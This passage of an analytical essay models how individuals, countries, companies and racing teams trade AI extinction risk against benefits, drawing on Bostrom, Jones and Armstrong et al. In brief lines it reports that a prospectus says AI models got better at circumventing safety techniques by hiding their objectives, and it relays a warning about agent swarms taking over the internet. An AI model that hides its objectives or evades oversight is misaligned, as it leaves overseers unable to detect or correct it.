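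The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it then lengthens the average life if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The more useful question is how long to wait if safety research is making progress. Suppose that people die at a rate of m a year and that research removes a fraction r of the remaining risk each year. Another year's delay lowers the risk by rp. It also means that a fraction m of the population dies before the launch, and those people lose the benefits they would have had with probability 1 − p. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, which gives

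p/(1 − p) = m/r

With 40 years of life left on average, m is 2.5%. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, people should accept odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom's full calculation, which also counts the years people live while they wait, gives about 19%. The best delay is eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%.

A planner who cares about humanity's survival, and not about who is alive to see it, would wait much longer. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. The same formula applies, but m is now the yearly chance of that other catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of about 3% over a century for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war, or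 roughly 0.03% a year combined. If research still removes 10% of the risk each year, and a successful launch would end the other dangers, the planner should wait until the risk falls to about 0.3%. Starting from 20%, that takes about 40 years instead of eight months, and nearly two-thirds of the people alive at the start would die during the wait. If research removes only 1% a year, the planner would launch at about 3%, in line with Binder's finding that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warns that people who mainly value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks.

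Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people don't have the preferences Bostrom assigns to them. He expects that few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a shot at living to 1,000. Many people also care about what happens after they die. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a step, and complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the existing-people view, all things considered, and had meant to work out what one part of a reasonable outlook implies. He added that governments in practice put little weight on people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true of most government budgets, but a planner for the whole world is supposed to correct for what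 governments neglect, and governments give foreigners little more weight than they give people in the far future.

A commenter in the same discussion objected that Bostrom treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side case, although it might save many of the same people. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would make it worth waiting longer. If drugs could slow ageing within a decade or two, most people now alive could survive the wait for a safer system, and their interests would conflict much less with those of later generations.

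Even when he considers only existing people, Bostrom usually finds that the best plan includes a pause. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, and faster progress makes waiting more valuable. If research removed half the remaining risk each year, the risk at which people should launch would fall from 19% to about 3%. He therefore favours developing the system quickly and then holding it back for a few months to a few years before full deployment. He also lists ways a pause could do harm, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or handing it to less scrupulous developers.

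## Whether benefits to others close or reverse the gap

The country in the earlier example accepted too much risk because it kept 30% of the gain and bore only 4% of the harm. But much of the value of AI may go to people in other countries. If the country's share of the gain, b, falls below its share of the harm, h, it becomes too cautious about building.

Suppose the country keeps only 2% of the gain and everything else stays the same. The highest risk it will accept falls to 0.5%, half the planner's limit. If the true risk is 0.7%, the country expects to gain 0.020 and lose 0.028, so it refuses to build. The world's expected gain from building is 0.99 and its expected loss is 0.69, so the refusal leaves the world worse off by an expected 0.30.

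Matthew Barnett made a similar argument in May 2025, in a comment on the essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (AGI is AI that can match people at most tasks). He wrote that extinction would kill the engineers and investors who caused it, and that higher incomes and medical breakthroughs would reach people far beyond the company that made them possible. A developer that considered only its own gains and losses would then already be taking into account a large part of everyone's. Barnett thinks developers move at different speeds because they disagree about the facts, not because of a tragedy of the commons.

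Barnett based this claim on Jones's model of growth and extinction risk. The model cannot show whether he is right, because it has a single planner who receives all the gains and suffers all the losses, so there are no outsiders to harm. The answer depends on how widely the benefits spread.

### What innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 3% of the value that major technological advances created in the second half of the twentieth century. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) cite his figure and find a similar pattern for chatbots. They asked American adults whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a random sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the mean amount users wanted was $124.50, but the median was only about $11, so a minority of users get most of the value. The mean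 implies a total of $172 billion a year across 115 million users, while the main developers' worldwide consumer revenue was about $14 billion. An update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the value to users at $183 billion in July 2026.

Even if all of that $14 billion came from Americans and none of it went to costs, the developers would have kept only about 8% of the total. Collis earlier calculated a share of about 7% for 2024. Neither figure includes what businesses pay for AI or gain from it.

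These estimates show how companies and their customers divide the value, and the customers in the survey were all American. A country's benefit share includes what its own users gain. If its companies keep a fraction s of the value, and its users get a fraction u of the rest, then

b = s + (1 − s)u

If s is 3% and users everywhere gain equally, b is 6.9% for a country with 4% of the world's people. That is 1.7 times its share of the harm, compared with 7.5 times in the original example. For b to fall below h, the country's users would have to gain less than about a quarter as much per person as users worldwide. For China, which has 17.1% of the harm, b would fall below h if its users gained less than about 85% of the world average.

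### Cures, cheap services and the value of a dollar

Foreigners may gain more than their share if AI is most useful where doctors and teachers are scarce. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that developing countries can benefit without building the largest models. Cheap tools that work on basic phones can reach millions of people, and AI is already speeding up medical screening and improving weather forecasts for farmers. B&FT's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in amid weak growth* (2026) reports that the Bank thinks AI could let these countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments fix shortages of power, connectivity and skills.

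An extra dollar also does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, treats a 1% rise in income as equally valuable to anyone. Output per head is about $85,000 in the United States, and average income is about $4,200 in developing countries outside China. On this view, an extra dollar does about 20 times as much good in those countries as in the United States.

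Suppose the original country's 30% is a share of the dollars, and the planner counts each dollar that goes to a poor country 20 times. If poor countries receive 4% of the dollars, b falls from 30% to 17%. If they receive 34%, b falls to 4% and equals h. If they receive more than 34%, the country is too cautious. A cure for a disease that mostly kills people in poor countries could bring b close to zero for a rich country that developed it.

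Measuring both benefits and harms in dollars also narrows the gap. The United States produces about 26% of the world's output. If the value of a life rises in line with income, the US share of the harm is also about 26%, and a 30% share of the benefits is only 1.1 times as large. Part of the original excess could come from measuring gains in dollars but harm in number of deaths. A planner who counts every life equally would reject the dollar measure of harm, but should then also give more weight to a dollar gained by a poor person.

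### Personal danger and the politics of delay

Jones's figures give some support to Barnett's point about the people who build AI. With γ at 2, Jones's planner would accept a 7.1% risk of extinction for infinite consumption and a 4.9% risk for 10% growth. So a founder who expected unlimited wealth, while everyone else got 10% growth, would accept a risk only about 1.5 times as high as everyone else would. But this applies only to founders who want to consume more. Someone who wants power, or wants to be the person who built the first superintelligence, may value success much more.

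Caution can also harm others. When a government restricts chip exports or delays a new model, people worldwide may wait longer for AI's benefits, while the officials responsible can take credit at home. An official who expects blame for a disaster but no credit for a cure will count only part of the country's gain from AI. In the original example, though, the official would have to ignore at least 87% of that gain to be more cautious than the planner. That seems plausible for cures that would arrive after the official leaves office, but less so for jobs and investment, which politicians like to take credit for. Export controls are also weak evidence of excess caution, because a country can use them to slow a rival while taking as much risk as before at home.

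### How the gains are spreading so far

In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) estimated how much working time AI saves in 86 countries. They used samples of about a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and valued each hour saved at local wages. The total came to $2.7 trillion a year, and high-income countries received 96% of it. The savings were worth 4.2% of GDP in those countries, 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones.

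The total is uncertain because other reasonable assumptions about usage give figures from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion, and because Claude estimated the hours saved. The split between countries does not depend on those usage assumptions, but it does depend on the assumption that use of other AI products is spread across countries in the same way as use of Claude. China is missing because Anthropic does not operate there.

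*What will AI do to global inequality*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the World Bank's optimism with the UN Development Programme's warning that inequality between countries will rise. It puts the population of low- and middle-income countries at 6.8 billion, which leaves about 1.4 billion people in high-income countries, or a fifth of the world outside China. If that fifth receives 96% of the value, its people each gain, on average, about 4.7 times the overall average. The ratio falls to about 3 if gains are counted as a percentage of income, which gives more weight to a poor person's dollar.

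Forecast longer-run effects are spread more evenly across countries but still favor advanced economies. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) models the effect on growth and finds that it could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would reduce the difference but probably not remove it. The BIS's *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026) also expects advanced economies to do better at first, and results to vary widely among the others.

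Coefficient Giving assumes that poor countries eventually automate as much as rich ones, but about ten years later. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. After 25 years, average income in the developing world would be about a fifth of what immediate adoption would have brought, but people there would still end up far richer than they are now. At Coefficient Giving's 4% discount rate, a ten-year delay reduces the value of a lasting gain by only a third.

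Based on these findings, the table shows the highest risk that a typical rich country would accept when the planner would accept 1%. The third row assumes that growth effects are twice as large in rich countries as elsewhere.

| Evidence | b/h | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved today, in dollars (Fan and Nguyen) | 4.7 | 4.5% |
| Time saved today, as a percentage of income (Fan and Nguyen) | 3.1 | 3.0% |
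| Growth effects twice as large in rich countries (Cerutti and colleagues) | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| Equal percentage gains after a ten-year delay (Coefficient Giving) | 1.3 | 1.3% |

The gap shrinks as the gains spread and nearly closes in the last row, but it does not reverse in any row. A country that also owns the leading AI companies would have a higher ratio because it would receive their profits too. The case that countries are too cautious is therefore weakest for the United States. It is stronger for China, whose large population gives it a large share of the harm. If China captured 10% of the gain, it would accept a risk of only 0.6%.

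### Gains that come at others' expense

Military superiority helps one country by harming others, unlike the benefits considered so far. It is worth having only if others lack it. Suppose the ordinary benefits of AI spread evenly, so that the country with 4% of the world's people gets 4% of them. Success also gives that country a strategic advantage worth 0.10 and leaves other countries worse off by 0.10. The world's total gain is still 1, but the country's own gain is now 0.14, and it will accept a risk of 3.4%.

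Ordinary trade can produce a mild version of this, in which a country gains slightly from a change that would hurt both sides if they were equals. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) models two countries, one with more AI capital than the other. Moderate economic barriers between them make the AI-rich country 0.08% better off, mainly because it can trade on better terms. When the two countries have equal AI capital and equal access to credit, the same barriers leave each of them 0.42% worse off.

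A country can also withhold benefits that would otherwise spread. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxes on AI use, points out that a few rich countries have legal authority over most AI chips, while other countries have to rent them. A government that intends to share its AI may change its mind once it has a decisive lead, so today's open access is weak evidence of what share of the benefits from a much more powerful system would go to other countries.

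Nordhaus's 3% may not apply to AI either. Innovators usually keep little of the benefit because competitors copy them and prices fall, but a company that needs enormous data centres to compete may face few competitors. Participants at an IMF workshop singled out market structure and economies of scale as important to AI's effects. Proenca (2026, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*) expects income to go to whoever owns the robots, capital to flow to rich countries, and poor countries to find exporting harder. If some poor countries ended up worse off than without AI, their losses would reduce the world's gain and raise the leading country's share of it.

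### Safety spending and foreign lives

Even if the gains spread evenly, a country would still spend too little on safety. Take a country with 4% of both the gain and the harm, and a system that starts with a 0.9% risk. Building is worthwhile for both the country and the world. Halving the risk would cost 0.07, as before, but reduce the country's expected loss by only 0.02, so the country builds without any safety work. The world's expected net gain is then 0.10. If the country had reduced the risk to the planner's 0.1%, that net gain would have been about 0.68, after subtracting the cost of the safety work.

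If the system started with a 10% risk, the same country would not build at all, because halving the risk even once would cost more than the country's entire share of the gain. The world would lose a project worth 0.44 with proper safety work. In that case the country is too cautious, but it would build if others helped pay for safety.

A government that justifies going ahead by pointing to the foreigners AI would cure or lift out of poverty also has to count the foreigners AI might kill. If it counted the whole world's gains but only its own citizens' losses, it would accept a 20% risk in the example, which is worse than the 7% it accepts when it ignores foreigners altogether. Counting both foreigners' gains and their losses moves a government towards the planner's choice, whether it would otherwise accept too much risk or too little. The country with 2% of the gain and 4% of the harm accepts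 a risk of 0.5% if it ignores foreigners, and about 0.9% if it gives each of them a tenth of the weight it gives a citizen.

### What would settle the sign

To find out whether a country's people gain more or less per head than the world average, researchers could start by running the American chatbot survey in other countries and adding the gains to businesses. They would also need to know who owns the AI, because a country can use a great deal of AI and still keep little of what the AI earns. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models a country in which foreigners own part of the AI and its earnings go abroad.

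Usage data from China would help most, because China is the most likely of the leading developers to have a b below h. But even better data on chatbots would reveal little about a system that could cure ageing or disable another country's weapons. Someone would have to estimate how much of the gain from such a system would be better health, which can spread to other countries, and how much would be power over others. They would also have to estimate whether governments would keep access open after one of them had won.

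## Why companies bear less of the harm than countries do

In the earlier examples, the United States bore about 4% of the harm because a catastrophe would kill its citizens along with everyone else. A company has no citizens, and the most it can lose is everything it owns. If it cannot pay its debts, its shareholders' shares become worthless, but they keep their houses and savings. This rule, called *limited liability*, lets people invest in a business without risking all they have. It also means that when a company does more damage than it can pay for, the victims bear the rest.

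Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* when it doesn't have enough money to pay what a court orders. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that people who cannot pay for all the damage they might do will ignore any liability beyond their assets when deciding how safe to be.

### A $5 trillion cyberattack

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes and develops an example from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. In the example, someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball put Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so the company's losses could equal at most 16% of the damage. He concluded that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such harms if doing so costs them money today.

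Baker thinks this understates the incentive, since losing the whole company is a large loss, but he also thinks the real cap is lower because much of a company's value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis. He assumes the company would go bankrupt after paying about $400 billion. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company. With a curve like the one in the earlier model of safety spending, the company spends $13.3 million on safety. That is more than a third of the $35.2 million that would be best for society, but it leaves 12.5 times as much risk as that amount would.

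Ball's valuation is out of date. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at the close that day at about $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. Both used a price of about $97 a share, so they must have counted different numbers of shares.

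| Most the company can lose | Share of the $5 trillion damage | Risk left, as a multiple of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4 trillion (Baker) | 8% | 12.5 |
| $0.8 trillion (Ball) | 16% | 6.3 |
| $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan) | 26% | 3.8 |
| $1.75 trillion (ABC News) | 35% | 2.9 |

A more valuable company has more to lose, so it should take more care to prevent a disaster of a given size. These shares are upper limits, though, because the company would pay only if victims traced the attack to it and won in court. The company also has no financial reason to reduce damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. If a safeguard reduced the damage from $5 trillion to $2 trillion, the world would save $3 trillion, but a company worth $1.75 trillion would still lose its full value.

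A company can bear more of the harm from a smaller disaster than its country does. If the damage is $1 trillion and the courts award all of it, a company worth $1.75 trillion pays the full amount. As the damage grows, the company's share shrinks, while the country's share stays roughly the same. The company's share falls below the United States' 4.2% when the damage passes about $42 trillion, which is more than a third of the world's yearly output.

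The company would bear only a tiny share of the harm from extinction. At the usual $10 million per life, the lives of everyone on Earth are worth $82,000 trillion, and the company's $1.75 trillion loss is 0.002% of that. Suppose the company cares only about its balance sheet and keeps 3% of the gain from AI, the share Nordhaus estimated for past innovators. In the example where the planner accepts a 1% risk, the company would accept a 93% risk. If lives were worth only a tenth as much on average, it would still accept about 59%.

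Insurance could make a company pay for some of this risk in advance, through its premiums. But Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.)

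### Shareholders who own a little of everything

Many large investors hold shares in thousands of companies, so a disaster that one company causes can hurt the rest of their portfolio. Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, and $3 trillion of the $5 trillion damage falls on listed companies other than the developer. The developer pays its entire $1.75 trillion to the victims in proportion to their losses. The fund loses $17.5 billion on its shares in the developer and, after compensation, another $19.5 billion on its other shares. Preventing the attack is therefore worth about twice as much to the fund as to someone who owns 1% of the developer and nothing else.

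Ownership by diversified funds probably doesn't restrain developers much at present. When Anthropic began trading, it was not yet in the S&P 500 index, so funds that track that index did not own it. A diversified fund also profits when AI makes the developer's customers more productive, which gives it a reason to want faster development. And the death of someone who owns no shares hardly affects the fund's returns.

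Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value the shares less for that reason. The duty allows directors to be cautious, but it does not specify how much profit to give up for a given reduction in risk. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that market incentives have already prevailed at both companies.

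### Executives who would die too

Executives risk their own lives in an extinction, however little their company can lose. This was part of Barnett's argument that developers already take much of the harm into account. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that fear of death may not be enough, because the benefits can outweigh a small personal risk, and because holding back reduces the risk less if others would take it anyway.

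Suppose an executive thinks the chance of extinction is 10% if her company keeps going and still 9% if it stops, because its rivals would continue. Stopping would lower her own chance of dying by one percentage point, which is worth $100,000 to her if she values her life at $10 million. A founder with billions would no doubt pay far more for that reduction, but would have to give up the company to get it. A planner would count everyone's deaths, and the same reduction would prevent 82 million of them on average.

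The economist James Miller applies similar reasoning to employees in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone may still stay, since anyone who quits would just be replaced by someone slightly less skilled. One commenter accepted this for ordinary staff but doubted that it excused a chief executive, who decides where the company's money goes. This is a good objection, because the head of a leading company can move thousands of people from building stronger models to making them safe, and rivals may have trouble replacing that work quickly.

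### Companies that are falling behind

A company that expects to fail has little to lose from a disaster, so it has reason to accept more risk. Suppose a rushed release would make a company worth $100 billion if it goes well and nothing if it causes a disaster. A leading company that would be worth $90 billion if it waited should accept at most a 10% risk of disaster. A struggling company that would be worth only $10 billion if it waited should accept up to 90%, even though it faces the same danger and its managers may be just as prudent.

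Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists both this survival motive and the hope of a government bailout among the distortions that can make companies careless. If the leading company's shareholders expected a bailout to leave them with $50 billion after a disaster, the highest risk they would accept would double from 10% to 20%.

Even successful developers face some pressure to keep up. Anthropic told investors that it must keep releasing new models to stay competitive and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*.

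### Warnings from people who keep building

Several people who build advanced AI also say that it could be disastrous. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20% in February 2025. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Nolan gives Amodei's range as 10% to 25%. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade above 10%.

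That same month, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Ortutay (2026) mentions the warning in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, her account of the prospectus Anthropic published in October. In November the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion.

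Amodei's 25% figure for the risk of catastrophe covers AI as a whole, whoever builds it. He may think that Anthropic adds little to the danger or even reduces it, so the figure doesn't show that he would tolerate a 25% risk. A planner might also accept a risk that high, depending on what the AI does. In Jones's model, with γ at 2, the most risk a planner would accept is 4.9% for an AI that only speeds up growth, but 29% for one that also halves the death rate.

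The leaders may be carrying on because they expect safety work to succeed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei wrote that people can overcome the risks if they act decisively and that "our odds are good". If so, going ahead would be less reckless than his percentages suggest. But Nolan reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and the company may become less able to measure how well it has aligned them.

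Leaders may also believe that their own company is safer than the others. Schneier and Sanders recount that the founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, feared what other companies would do with AI and presented their own as uniquely trustworthy. At most one company can be the safest, so some leaders who believe this about their own must be wrong. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the harsher charge that Anthropic's early researchers sped up AI while giving flawed safety reasons for doing so. People who are unusually confident that they can handle a danger may also be more likely to found a company that creates it. Trout expects overconfidence, among other biases, in such a young industry.

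A third possibility is that the leaders are exaggerating the risk, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Anthropic's prospectus cannot settle this. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, but companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because a shareholder who was warned has a weaker case in court. The survey of published AI researchers is better evidence, because most of them have no company to promote. The leaders' figures are mostly above its median of 5% or 10%, but not wildly higher. Even some sceptics think the belief is sincere. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport writes that talking to people connected to the companies convinced him that their commitment to futurist ideas explains much of their irresponsible behaviour, more than pressure to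 sell shares does.

### Why a company may want rules for everyone

A company can ask for regulation while building as fast as possible without being hypocritical. Companies can be in the same position as the two countries in the earlier example. Neither country would buy a safety measure alone, but both would gain from a rule that made them both buy it.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach a similar result in a model of companies racing to build human-level AI, described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Each company might prefer a slower and safer race but find it hard to slow down alone. Some may even continue when they expect a loss on average, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. A company in that situation could sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, even if it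 never slowed down on its own.

An AI company's reputation can also suffer from a careless rival's mistake, even if the company has paid for its own safety measures. Ortutay reports that Anthropic told investors a serious accident with another developer's AI could hurt Anthropic's business.

Large companies also have a less admirable reason to want rules, because they can afford compliance better than newcomers can. The rules a company asks for give some indication of its motives. Controls on chip exports mostly hold back foreign rivals, so an American developer's support for them reveals little about whether it would accept limits on itself. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that export controls and transparency laws "are not enough", and company leaders have since backed calls to slow down together. It would be better evidence of their motives if they kept supporting such limits once a specific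 rule would delay their own next model.

### When a government corrects the incentive

A government has more reason than a company to prevent a catastrophe, because it answers to the people who would die in one. If the United States could make a developer follow the country's interests, the developer would accept a 7% risk in the original example instead of 93%. That is still seven times the planner's 1%, but most of the excess risk would be gone.

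To do this, the government has to act before the damage occurs. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability after the event is not enough by itself and is partly counterproductive, especially because society relies on developers to discover the risks. He wants public institutions or neutral experts to check the developers' work in advance. In May 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly planning to vet the most advanced models before release, but Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, discussed why the executive branch has no clear legal authority to make vetting compulsory.

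A government may come to share a company's incentive to accept too much risk. It taxes profits that the company earns abroad, while most of the people who would die in a catastrophe live in other countries and cannot vote in its elections. Officials may also listen more to a few companies that lobby hard than to millions of people who each face a small risk.

Security aims can make a government less cautious than an AI developer, and can lead it to penalize the developer for keeping limits on its models. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August,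 but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

Companies can also have less incentive to prevent catastrophic losses if the government covers them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses too large for private insurers, along with independent checks on AI systems. Without strict checks, taxpayers would cover losses that companies already have too little reason to prevent.

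Schneier and Sanders propose that the United States nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. As the owner, the government would care about the deaths of 340 million citizens and not just the value of its shares. But it would also gain all the profits and any military advantage from the AI, and it would be regulating itself.

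## How a race to be first lowers safety

Even a government that regulated its own AI project perfectly could fall behind rivals abroad if it took the time to make its system safe. Companies face the same trade-off with their competitors.

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented a simple model of the trade-off between speed and safety, which many later models of AI races build on. In the model, teams take large risks even though they would all be better off with full safety, and they usually take larger risks when they know more about each other.

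### The rules of the race

In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum μ (mu). It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability p = 1 − s.

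A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the teams' *enmity*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Full precautions lower a team's score by one point. If μ is 1.5, a team with a capability of 1.4 that takes full precautions scores 0.4 and loses to a team with a capability of 0.6 that takes none. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team can gain by skipping precautions. When μ is close to zero, capability hardly matters and the teams take almost no precautions.

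The examples below use two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5.

### When no team knows its own strength

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The teams are then all in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level, s.

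To find that s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon). This has two effects:

- **It wins more often.** The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have come second by less than ε, which has a probability of ε/μ. Winning raises the team's expected payoff from (1 − e)s to s, a gain of es. The cut is therefore worth ε × es/μ.
- **It is less safe when it wins.** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the chance of disaster is now higher by ε. This costs it ε/n.

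If the gain is larger than the cost, every team wants to cut its safety further. If the cost is larger, every team wants to be safer. The teams settle where the two are equal:

es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, they choose full safety.

In the example, s is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. To see why the teams don't stay at a safer level, suppose both start at 0.90. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.0060 from winning more often and loses 0.0050 from the added danger, so both teams make the cut. The gain shrinks with each further cut, because winning is worth less to a team when its AI is more likely to fail. At 0.75 the gain has fallen to 0.0050, equal to the loss, so neither team cuts further.

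### When each team knows only its own strength

Now suppose each team learns its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Its safety in equilibrium is

s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. In the example, this is half its capability.

A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. Suppose the rival's safety is half its capability, so its score is also half its capability. If a team with capability x and safety s cuts its safety by ε, it can overtake a rival up to 2ε more capable, which raises its chance of winning by 2ε/1.5. The gain is that increase multiplied by s. The team would have won anyway with probability x/1.5, so the loss from the cut is ε × x/1.5. The gain and the loss are equal when s is x/2.

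A weak team has little to lose by cutting safety, because it would rarely have won anyway. In the example, a team with a capability of 0.3 wins one race in five and chooses a safety of only 0.15. When weak teams cut safety, their scores rise, which shrinks strong teams' lead. Scores now range from 0 to 0.75, half as wide a range as when no team knew its own capability, so the same cut in safety moves a team past twice as many rivals.

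Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses a safety of 0.75, the same level every team chose when it knew nothing, and weaker teams choose less. The more capable team still wins. Its capability averages 1 and its safety averages 0.5, so the average risk is 50%.

### When everyone knows everyone's strength

If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ (delta). The runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, overtaking gives the runner-up a payoff of slightly less than s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s, where e is the share of the payoff a team loses when its rival wins. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety level at Δ/e, or at full safety if its lead is at least e.

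In the example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3. The runner-up could overtake it only by taking no precautions, and disaster would be certain if it won. The runner-up doesn't expect to win, so it takes no precautions anyway, and this stops the leader from being any safer. A follower can therefore make the race dangerous even if it never builds anything.

The average risk is about 52%. The average lead is 0.5, which would give a risk of 50% if all of the lead went toward safety. But in one race in nine the lead is more than 1, and the lead beyond 1 adds no safety because the leader is already fully safe.

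The table compares the three cases for some particular pairs of teams.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if neither knows anything | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.3 | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 25% | 75% | 60% |
| Average over all races | 25% | 50% | 52% |

### Why knowing more can be worse

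A team that doesn't know its position in the race has to choose one level of safety for every position it might be in, including those where it is well ahead and cutting safety would only add danger. Once it knows its position, it can cut safety when it is weak or the race is close. It can also be more careful when it is far ahead, but safety can't go above 1, which limits how much this helps.

Public knowledge is only slightly riskier than private knowledge in the example, but the difference grows as skill becomes more important. If μ is 3, the risk is zero when the teams know nothing, 15% when they know their own capability and 30% when they know everyone's. With private knowledge, the race is dangerous only if the winner is weak, which means that both teams must be weak. With public knowledge, it is dangerous whenever the two teams are close in capability, which is much more common. The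 chance that both teams are in the bottom tenth of the range is 1%, while the chance that they are within a tenth of the range of each other is 19%.

This result does not make secrecy a good policy in general. It concerns knowledge of who is ahead, and a team could reveal how it tests its models without revealing that. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements depend on. Whether public or private knowledge is safer also changes when enmity is lower or when luck helps decide who wins.

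Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs and could see who was ahead. In each round, a player moved one step by developing safely or one and a half steps by developing unsafely. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback.

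Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Being behind made unsafe choices more likely among pairs who had both just played safe, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. The effect did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice. These findings were exploratory, and the data did not support the preregistered hypotheses. For example, players were no more careful when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about a disaster that would hurt everyone.

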